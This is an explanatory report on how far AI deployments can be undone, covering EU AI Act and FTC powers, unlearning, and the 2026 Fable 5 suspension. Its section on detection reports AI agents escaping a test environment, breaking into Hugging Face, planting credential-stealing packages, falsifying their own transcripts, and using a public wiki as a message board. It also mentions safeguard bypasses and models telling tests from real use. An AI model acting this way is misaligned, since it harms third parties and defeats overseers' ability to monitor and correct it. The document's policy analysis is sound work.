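# How reversible are AI deployments once regulators decide they were harmful?

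## What does it mean to undo an AI deployment?

Deploying an AI system means making it available to the public, to paying customers, or to staff inside one organisation. If a regulator later concludes that the system is doing harm, it can try to undo the deployment by ordering the developer to switch the system off, going after copies already in circulation, or making someone repair the damage. How well these measures work depends a good deal on how the developer released the system, and especially on who now holds a copy.

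Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, it received an order barring every foreign national from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune just after midnight, reported that the shutdown had happened late that evening. It took less than seven hours, for a product that Anthropic said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

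Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), a model that turns text into long conversations between up to four synthetic voices, went differently. Microsoft published it for anyone to download on August 25, 2025. Eleven days later, the company announced that people had used the tool in unintended ways and that it had removed the code. Volunteers calling themselves vibevoice-community (2025) had made a backup the day before the announcement, when the original pages went down. They still offer the models and have added software for training them on new voices.

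The US government feared that hostile users might get around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and Microsoft acted on its own initiative, so neither company was responding to a regulator's finding of harm. Such a finding would not have much changed what they could do, though. Anthropic could close a service that it ran, while Microsoft could delete only its own copy.

### Who holds a copy

Copying a model means copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training and uses to turn a request into an answer. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with their training data and code. For undoing a release, most of these distinctions matter less than whether the weights have left the developer's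 control.

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls. People reach it through an app, and other software reaches it through an API, an interface that carries requests to the model and returns its answers. Users keep the answers and whatever they did with them, but no part of the model. Several companies may serve the same model at once. Customers could reach Fable 5, for example, through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as through Anthropic. Even then, every request passes through a service that a known company can shut off. Hosting also makes repair easy because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to all its users at once.

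In an open-weight release, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call these models "open source", although most developers withhold the training code and data. The weights alone are enough to run the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) describes copies going onto personal computers, onto rented cloud machines, and to companies that specialise in running other people's models. By default, the developer sees none of this use. Some users will also train the model further or alter it, producing a derivative model with its own weights.

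Integration means building a model into another organisation's product, workflow or decisions, so that these come to depend on it. For example, Anthropic has announced that the technology services company DXC will integrate Claude models into systems that banks and airlines rely on. Both hosted and open-weight models can be integrated. A bank that uses a hosted model through an API has software written around the model and staff who are used to working with it, even though it has no copy of the weights. If the bank instead runs downloaded weights on its own machines, it has a copy as well.

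A single model can be deployed in all these ways. In autumn 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's Gemma had fabricated criminal allegations against her. VentureBeat reported that Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, its web tool for developers, but kept it available through the API. In a letter released by her office in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), she objected that developers had already exported the weights into hundreds of applications, which would keep running whatever Google did to AI Studio. Blackburn was the injured party and was writing to make a case, so her figures deserve some caution, but her account of the mechanics matches what Kapoor and colleagues had described the year before.

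### Stopping, retrieving, restoring

Undoing an AI deployment can mean three different things. The first is stopping further use by closing the channels through which people reach the system. The second is retrieving or disabling copies that have already passed through those channels. The third is restoring the affected people and institutions to where they would have been without the deployment. In product law, ending further supply is called withdrawal and getting back what customers already have is called recall, though the definitions vary by statute.

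Researchers have met the same problem with single actions by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into five classes according to what someone could afterwards restore or compensate, and by default has the agent ask permission before actions in the upper three. In one of its examples, someone can delete a public message, but the people who read it may still know what it said. In another, someone can recover a file from a saved copy, but putting the old version back may erase a colleague's later work. Restoring something can therefore cause new damage once others have built on it. Compensation may arrive only after the harm is complete.

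*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences as well as by the command, a rule well suited to whole deployments. Reverting a file on one's own computer does not retract a release that has gone out to others. By this standard, Microsoft's removal of VibeVoice achieved much less than the successful command suggests.

Stopping an AI system may not restore what people lost because of it, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows. The Dutch tax office used an algorithm to look for benefits fraud by parents, which led to false accusations against thousands of them, according to NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024). Between 2004 and 2019, officials stopped parents' benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes. Marriages broke up and families lost their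 homes. Social workers took more than 1,600 children away from affected parents, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

The benefit stops ended in 2019, but the recovery operation was still running at the end of 2025, according to the government's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). By February 2024 the state had taken over or cancelled €887 million of parents' debts and arrears, most of it connected with the scandal. A year later a committee warned that full recovery for all the affected parents might take 15 to 20 years, as NL Times reported in *Benefits scandal compensation could take 20 years if gov't doesn't intervene* (2025). The operation's stated aims also include acknowledging the injustice and helping families get past it, but the state cannot give back the years that some children spent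 away from home.

Software caused only part of this harm. Officials also caused some of it by demanding full repayment over trivial errors, and switching off the algorithm would have left those demands in place. When people have acted on a system's output, the harm lies in their decisions, so a regulator's order against the system does not undo it.

The table gives the expected result for each form of release under each of the three meanings of undoing. These expectations are based mostly on who holds the copies, and evidence from actual cases may prove some of them wrong.

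| Release form | Stopping further use | Retrieving or disabling copies | Restoring those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Likely, and within hours, if every company serving the model complies | Little to retrieve, since the weights stayed put; saved answers remain, and so do models trained on them (distillation) | Uncertain; depends on what people did with the answers |
| Integrated model | Likely where the organisation uses an API, at the risk of breaking services that depend on it; slower where it runs its own copy | Possible if each organisation cooperates | Difficult; someone has to find and reopen past decisions case by case |
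| Open-weight release | Partial; official downloads can end, but people with copies carry on | Unlikely; nobody has a list of the holders, and derivative models multiply | Difficult, and it may be unclear who should pay |

The bottom row is the least controversial. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a developer and its distribution channels can stop further access to published weights but cannot revoke existing copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible and international, and adds that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. "Irreversible" here means that a developer cannot get every copy back. Bengio and colleagues, who also use the word, observe that when hosting sites take a model down,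 many casual misusers lose access to it, though determined ones do not.

### Four measures of an undoing

Undoing a deployment can succeed to different degrees, which can be judged by four things: how fast it happens, how complete it is, how much it harms the people who had come to rely on the system, and whether it can itself be reversed if the regulator turns out to have been wrong.

The speed of undoing a deployment is the time between the decision and its effect, and it is meaningful only for a specific kind of undoing. Anthropic stopped use of Fable 5 in hours, for example, but the Dutch state may need two decades to restore the families.

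Completeness is the share of uses, copies or injuries that the action reaches. It is often easy to check for a hosted model, but it can't be calculated for published weights because nobody knows how many copies exist. An action can also reach too far. The order against Fable 5 covered foreign nationals, but the only practical way to obey it was to cut off Americans as well.

The loss to people who relied on the system is part of what economists would call the reversal cost, the loss to society from undoing an activity already under way. It tends to grow with time and integration, as people give up their older ways of working. In the case of Fable 5, it is hard to estimate. Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption, but the model had been out for only three days when the order arrived, so few organisations can have rebuilt much around it. A shutdown after three years would probably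 have disrupted far more of their work.

The last measure, whether the undoing can be undone, is easy to forget because it assumes that regulators make mistakes. The hosted model does well on this measure. On June 26 the government let a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described this as a return to the situation before the government stepped in. That is true of access but not quite true of the product. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often than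 before.

Whether the government was wrong is disputed. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same software flaws that had prompted the order, which suggests that the shutdown removed little danger. But Anthropic was arguing its own case, and officials lifted the controls only after two weeks of joint work and a change to the safeguards. If the order was a mistake, it resulted in less than three weeks of lost access.

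Mistakes in compensating people who were harmed are harder to reverse. In June 2026, NL Times (2026) relayed a report by the newspaper NRC that the Dutch state had compensated about 20,000 parents who had no right to the money. The government believed that its records of letters sent were incomplete, so it took parents at their word when they said they had not received one. The ministry did not explicitly deny the finding. It replied that it could not tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file, which would mean repeating much of the operation.

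### Before release or after it

All of this concerns after-the-fact intervention (ex post regulation), in which a regulator or court acts once a system is in use. The alternative is a pre-deployment gate (ex ante regulation), a check that a system must pass before anyone may release it. Companies can also set such gates for themselves, but they may forget to apply them. In 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted them a few hours later because they had missed a toxicity test that the company required. 404 Media reported that several people had by then downloaded the model and put it back online. The test would have delayed the release, but no step taken afterwards could replace it.

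Gates are not always better. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for firm data leave society exposed in the meantime. A gate forces a decision when the least is known about how people will use the system. Bengio and colleagues also report that testing before release has become less dependable because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Even a system that passes extensive checks can run into trouble later. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute were among those who spent thousands of hours in total probing Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. That testing was not strictly a gate, because nothing obliged Anthropic to wait for a pass, but it was thorough, and the order still came three days after release.

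Staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step and can stop at each one, falls between the two. Anthropic did a version of this by giving its Mythos model to a small group of users before offering Fable, with stronger safeguards, to everyone.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests, again for single actions, that the harder something is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should need beforehand. Applied to the table, this would put the strictest checks on open-weight releases and on systems about to be built into decisions about people's lives, and would leave more room for later correction where a company can switch the model off. The argument depends on the table's entries being accurate, and there have so far been few AI cases to test them against.

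Competition agencies have a longer record because they have had to undo mergers that had already taken legal effect. They usually do this by ordering a divestiture, the sale of a business or assets to restore a competitor. They have also counted how often those orders worked, which makes mergers a useful comparison.

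## What can regulators order after a model has been released?

A regulator needs legal authority to undo a release against a company's wishes. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains an unusually detailed set of such powers, and the EU has been able to use those covering general-purpose models since August 2026. The United States has no equivalent federal statute. Apart from the June directive to Anthropic, officials there have relied on consumer protection law, the courts and a few new state laws.

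### What the AI Act allows

The Act treats a model as one component of an AI system, which is a particular setup that someone can use. It has separate rules for each because, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, legislators first wrote rules for systems with a set purpose, then added rules for models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Under *Article 88*, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It does so through its AI Office. National authorities enforce the rules for most systems and can ask the Commission to act on a model.

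The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice, and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not sufficient. The mildest formal power is a request for information. Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to ask a provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) for the technical documentation that the Act requires, or for anything else it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

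If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*. It can also do this to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission set out the details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission's evaluators may ask for the weights, the servers that run the model and whatever access the developer's own employees have. They may also have the developer turn off logging that would show it what they are testing.

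The Commission's power to undo a release comes from *Article 93*, which lets it ask a provider to meet its ordinary obligations, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission may ask for risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal and recall requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, a condition that applies to all three. Read literally, this would let the Commission request a recall without first evaluating the model, though a court would probably ask why it had skipped the milder steps.

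Before requesting any measure, the AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed. A company that could lose the European market has a strong incentive to offer such commitments, so a serious case may well end in a negotiated fix instead of a recall.

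Article 93 measures are worded as requests, but a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores one risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation carries the same maximum fine. The Commission cannot shut down a model itself. If a company kept a model running, officials would have to go through the fining procedure, which starts with preliminary findings and gives the company at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

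The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. The only example the regulation gives is preventing a model from being made available on the market. A company might challenge the legal basis for interim measures, because the Act requires the Commission to write rules on evaluations and on safeguards in fining cases, and neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures.

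National authorities have their own powers over high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. Article 83 covers formal failings like missing documentation or registration. The authority sets a deadline for fixing them and restricts, prohibits, recalls or withdraws the system if the company misses it. Article 79 provides for similar action against systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

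Most of the duties behind this national route do not apply yet. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed the high-risk obligations to 2027 and 2028. The requirement that certain organisations assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system takes effect on 2 December 2027, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. So the EU can now act against the most advanced models, but its high-risk rules do not yet bind an algorithm like the one in the Dutch benefits scandal.

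### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. According to Cornelißen, more than 30 companies received a request, and most had not yet been in informal contact with the AI Office. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency.

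On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents, which had by then got into several outside organisations' systems. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that "in extreme cases and where necessary" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models. Cornelißen, quoting the news agency AFP, called this a threat. Regnier was not referring to any particular model, and his statement was also a fair summary of Article 93.

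The Commission then asked another round of questions. It had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic by 9 October, as dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. By late November, Uuk writes, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had effects and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged the EU to go further and use every measure up to removal from the market.

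The Commission had not done so by 6 December. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations of both companies to open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, which rules out an Article 93 measure against either company in the first four months. Officials may still have achieved something through informal pressure, but outsiders can't easily measure that.

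### What American officials can order

The closest American precedent for recalling a model is an order to delete it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, obtained such orders in three well-known settlements.

In 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, 90 days to delete every model or algorithm developed, even partly, with biometric information from the app's users. The agency alleged that the company had misled customers about face recognition, trained face recognition software on their pictures and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from data they had collected from children under 13 without proper parental consent. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition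 to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system had wrongly flagged customers. In 2023 the company accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. It also had to delete the system's images and any algorithms built from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, to show that it had complied. The risk of prosecution is a good reason to tell the truth, but a sworn statement doesn't check compliance as an inspection would, and it is very hard to prove that no copy survives on a forgotten backup. The order may also have affected the company less than it seems. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said that it had already released a newer model trained without Ever users' data.

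These cases offer only limited support for undoing AI deployments in general. All three companies settled, so no court had to decide the limits of what the FTC can order. The deletion orders also depended on how the companies had obtained or used people's data. If a model caused harm but its training data was lawful, the FTC would need another legal ground for ordering its deletion. The ban on Rite Aid is more relevant to such a case, because it was a response to what the system did to customers.

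A court can also issue an injunction, which orders a company to do something or stop doing it. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court. To win a permanent injunction in a federal court, a plaintiff normally has to show an irreparable injury that money cannot make good. The court also weighs the hardship on each side and the public interest, which brings in the effects on everyone who has come to rely on the system. If reversing the deployment would be very disruptive, that could count against an injunction even when the plaintiff has clearly been harmed. Plaintiffs have still asked for drastic orders. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI, the New York Times sought the destruction of models trained on its articles.

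State laws on advanced AI have so far focused on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act does not expressly authorize any official to take a model off the market. LawAI finds the reporting duties too narrow. Developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the catastrophic risk category starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The act does not let the emergency services office that receives the reports demand a technical investigation or even a follow-up. California's governor has since ordered officials to recommend amendments.

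### Removing data from a trained model

If the FTC had ordered Everalbum to delete only the photos, the company's software would have remained as capable as before. During training, each example slightly changes a great many weights, and its effects blend with those of all the other examples, so nobody can find one customer's face in the finished weights and remove it. Deleting the whole model removes that customer's contribution along with everything else the model learned. Retraining from scratch without the disputed data also removes it, but the developer has to pay for most of the training again.

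Unlearning is an attempt to do this more cheaply. Engineers adjust a finished model until it behaves as if it had never seen the data. But a model can pass tests of its behaviour while retaining much of the knowledge. Zhang and colleagues showed this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) by taking language models that had gone through unlearning and rounding their weights to four bits, a routine way to make a model smaller. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% after. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often erased the change. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che and colleagues found that they could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of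 further training, a tiny amount.

Both attacks require access to the weights. People who use a hosted model through an app cannot round its weights or retrain it, so unlearning may be an adequate remedy if the developer keeps the weights secure. It is a poor remedy for an open-weight release, because anyone can try to reverse the unlearning or keep using the original version. A regulator who accepts unlearning in place of deletion should find out who holds the weights and have someone attack the altered model before closing the case.

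### From detection to compliance

Before a regulator can stop anything, someone has to notice and report the harm, and officials have to gather enough proof to justify an order. The company then has to comply, though it may appeal first. OpenAI's incidents in 2026 show that much of the delay can come before an order is issued.

In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Researchers published details of the attack on 11 September. According to LawAI, OpenAI had not reported it to the AI Office. An Australian government health portal was breached in June, and OpenAI has not said whether it reported that breach.

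The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but even when a company does report, it may be hard to tell whether it did so promptly. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report, but Regnier would not say when. Cornelißen cites a report in The Next Web that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

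It is also unclear what counts as a serious incident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks the break-in could plausibly count only as harm to property, which lawyers usually take to mean harm to physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed also include serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, but another company could have argued that it didn't have to.

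Gathering proof takes even longer. About 1,200 agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident, roughly 700 of them in the attack itself, and some falsified their own transcripts, which an investigator would want to rely on. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July, and the Commission demanded information in October. In December, nearly five months after the disclosure, officials were still reading the replies and the Commission had not opened a formal case.

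If the Commission finds an infringement, it is not obvious what it should order. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, so there is nothing to withdraw from the market. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brings the whole episode within the reporting rules. But withdrawing Sol would not fix the testing procedures that failed. The Act also exempts research. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, while legal experts have questioned whether the law covers them. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt about models that escape from testing.

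Once the Commission acts, a company can try to slow the process through its procedural rights and the courts. A recital to the Act, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, gives providers the procedural rights in an earlier EU regulation on product checks. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, though officials can shorten that in an emergency. An appeal to the EU's courts does not suspend a decision automatically, but a judge can suspend it. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. These limits suggest how long the Commission thinks a case could last.

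For a hosted model, compliance may be the shortest stage. In June, Anthropic took only hours to comply with a directive that had not been through a procedure like the EU's. The time from order to shutdown is therefore a poor measure of how long people are exposed to the harm.

### What "recall" means for downloaded weights

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* has the Act's definitions. Withdrawal is any measure aimed at preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall is any measure "aiming to achieve" a system's return to the provider, or its removal from service, or the disabling of its use, after it has reached deployers, the people and organisations that use it. Both definitions are for AI systems. Article 93 applies the same words to models without defining them again, so the Commission would have to argue by analogy if it tried to recall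 a set of published weights.

Under the definition, a measure counts because of what it aims to do, even if it fails. A developer could delete its official copy, write to every user it knew of and ask other sites to take the files down. That might satisfy a recall request even if thousands of working copies were still in use. The rule is sensible for the developer, who cannot remove every copy. To remove the rest, officials would have to approach people other than the developer, and the rules on models give them little authority to do so.

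| Who has the weights | What officials could ask for | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | End downloads, shut its own hosted version, warn known users | It has no control over other people's copies |
| A site that hosts the files | Remove the files and known duplicates | It is not the model's provider, so officials need another law, perhaps the EU's rules for online platforms |
| A company that runs the model for customers or has built it into a product | Stop the service or take the product out of use | National authorities have to act on each system separately, and most high-risk duties are postponed |
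| The maker of a derivative model | Withdraw the derivative | Commission guidelines generally treat the maker as a new provider only if the changes used over a third of the original training compute |
| A private person | Very little | The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal, non-professional use |

Most people who adapt a model use far less computing power than the threshold in the row on derivative models, so they can remove its safeguards and publish the result without counting as the provider of a new model. The Commission could then address its request only to the original developer, who may never have heard of them.

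The third row is more promising because businesses have addresses, customers and something to lose, and an authority can check whether a commercial service is still running. A recall aimed at them could end much of the professional use of a model in Europe without retrieving private copies. That may be enough if the harm comes from a faulty product, but if it comes from a few people using the model for fraud or cyberattacks, those people are the least likely to comply.

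## Can access to a hosted model be cut off completely?

A hosted model is in one sense the easiest kind of AI system to withdraw, because nobody has to track down copies and the developer can stop serving it to everyone within hours. It is much harder to cut off only some people, or to keep a popular model switched off. Shutting a model down also doesn't take back what people got from it while it was running.

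### How developers cut access

Before a hosted model answers a request, the developer's servers look up the account, check its usage, choose which version of the model should reply, and often run the request through a filter. The developer can intervene at any of these steps.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sorted the options for restricting or withdrawing a deployed model into five categories: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, bans on particular uses, and shutdown. They wanted developers to have partial measures ready because customers come to depend on a model, which makes it tempting to delay a full shutdown. In one of their invented scenarios, a company lets customers make more requests per hour, AI agents built on its model become practical, and someone uses them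 to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, then lifts it months later, after identifying the culprits.

The table adds one measure to their five, replacement by an earlier version.

| Measure | What the developer does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Block accounts | Refuses requests from certain people, companies or places | People open new accounts or hide their location |
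| Limit use | Caps the number of requests per hour or day | Harm slows down but continues; users can spread requests over many accounts |
| Disable features | Filters some topics or turns off tools such as web access | Filters miss some harmful requests and stop some harmless ones |
| Ban certain uses | Changes the terms of service and looks for violations | The developer often can't tell what a customer does with the answers |
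| Go back to an earlier version | Sends requests to an older model | The older model may share the fault, or may break software written for the newer one |
| Shut down | Stops serving the model to anyone | Harmless users lose it too |

Replacing one model with another is now routine enough that Anthropic does it for single requests. When a filter blocks a user's request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

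Central control also lets a developer change a model without telling anyone. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic retreated from hidden limits on Fable 5 a day after launch, when AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". If a regulator ordered a developer to disable a feature, the developer could quietly turn it back on, so the regulator would need a way to test the model periodically.

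In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues urged developers to build the capacity to restrict a model quickly. OpenAI has since done so for its research. Its Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of November 2026. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), attributes the delay to permissions that the servers store for a short time. Each job needs permission whenever it requests more output from the model, and Control Room refuses once someone has marked the job as stopped. The job can still continue until its stored permission expires. OpenAI wants to make the halt immediate. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all such requests until it is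 working again.

The 35-second figure does not apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralised system with its own means of taking models offline. The figure also excludes the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act, which is likely to be nearly all of the delay for a regulator.

### The Fable 5 suspension

The fullest test so far of cutting off a public model began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic launched two versions of the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a few trusted partners for defending their software.

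*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) collects press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with senior officials on Thursday. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into giving information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld. Officials then held calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday.

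Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model.

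The order became a shutdown for everyone because Anthropic could not check users' nationality and blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". Anthropic therefore could not give access to a Canadian engineer working in Chicago, or to its own foreign employees. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that shutting everyone out may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but the company faced possible criminal penalties and had perhaps 90 minutes to act, so it is hard to see what narrower step would have been safe for it.

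The government acted quickly partly because it skipped most of the usual checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision. He said this kind of private notice to a company, called an "is-informed" letter, does not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). The letter's legal basis was also uncertain. Reddie points out that export controls traditionally apply to things that cross a border, whereas a hosted model's weights stay on their servers while people elsewhere use the model. Anthropic complied without a court ruling on whether that use counts as an export. A company that challenged the letter might have kept its model running longer.

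The government never published its reasons, and later accounts conflict. As a basis for the restrictions, Lutnick's letter cited only laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. The source close to Anthropic said nobody had told the company of a national security threat beforehand. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials had never raised the suspicion.

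Kessler told the committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing group. Anthropic later said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported their view accurately, the order did not rest on a finding that the safeguards were generally weak, but may have rested on a judgement that any leak from so capable a model was unacceptable.

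Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It objected that this order met none of those conditions and relied on a standard that was impossible to meet. No company can yet make a model that resists every attempt to bypass its safeguards, so consistently recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop every new release in the industry.

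Anthropic's later tests gave that complaint some support. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a software flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models.

The order seems to have fully achieved its immediate aim. Once Anthropic stopped serving the models, customers could not regain access by opening a new account or connecting through another country. The order was this effective because it went too far, cutting off everyone and not just foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to apply it to foreigners alone, the models would have kept running and some foreigners would have found a way to reach them.

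Good figures on what customers lost are hard to find. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5, but that doesn't establish that losing it harmed them. Most customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available, though switching could take work. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig suggested that companies find every internal tool, sales platform and coding system that might call either model, including those that switch to the newest model automatically, and then disable them or redirect their requests. Even a move to Opus 4.8 might need a fresh check against contracts, data rules or industry regulations.

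Restoring access took more steps than removing it. After the government lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds had to wait until Anthropic could reconnect them. On most subscription plans, people could at first use only half of their weekly allowance for Fable 5.

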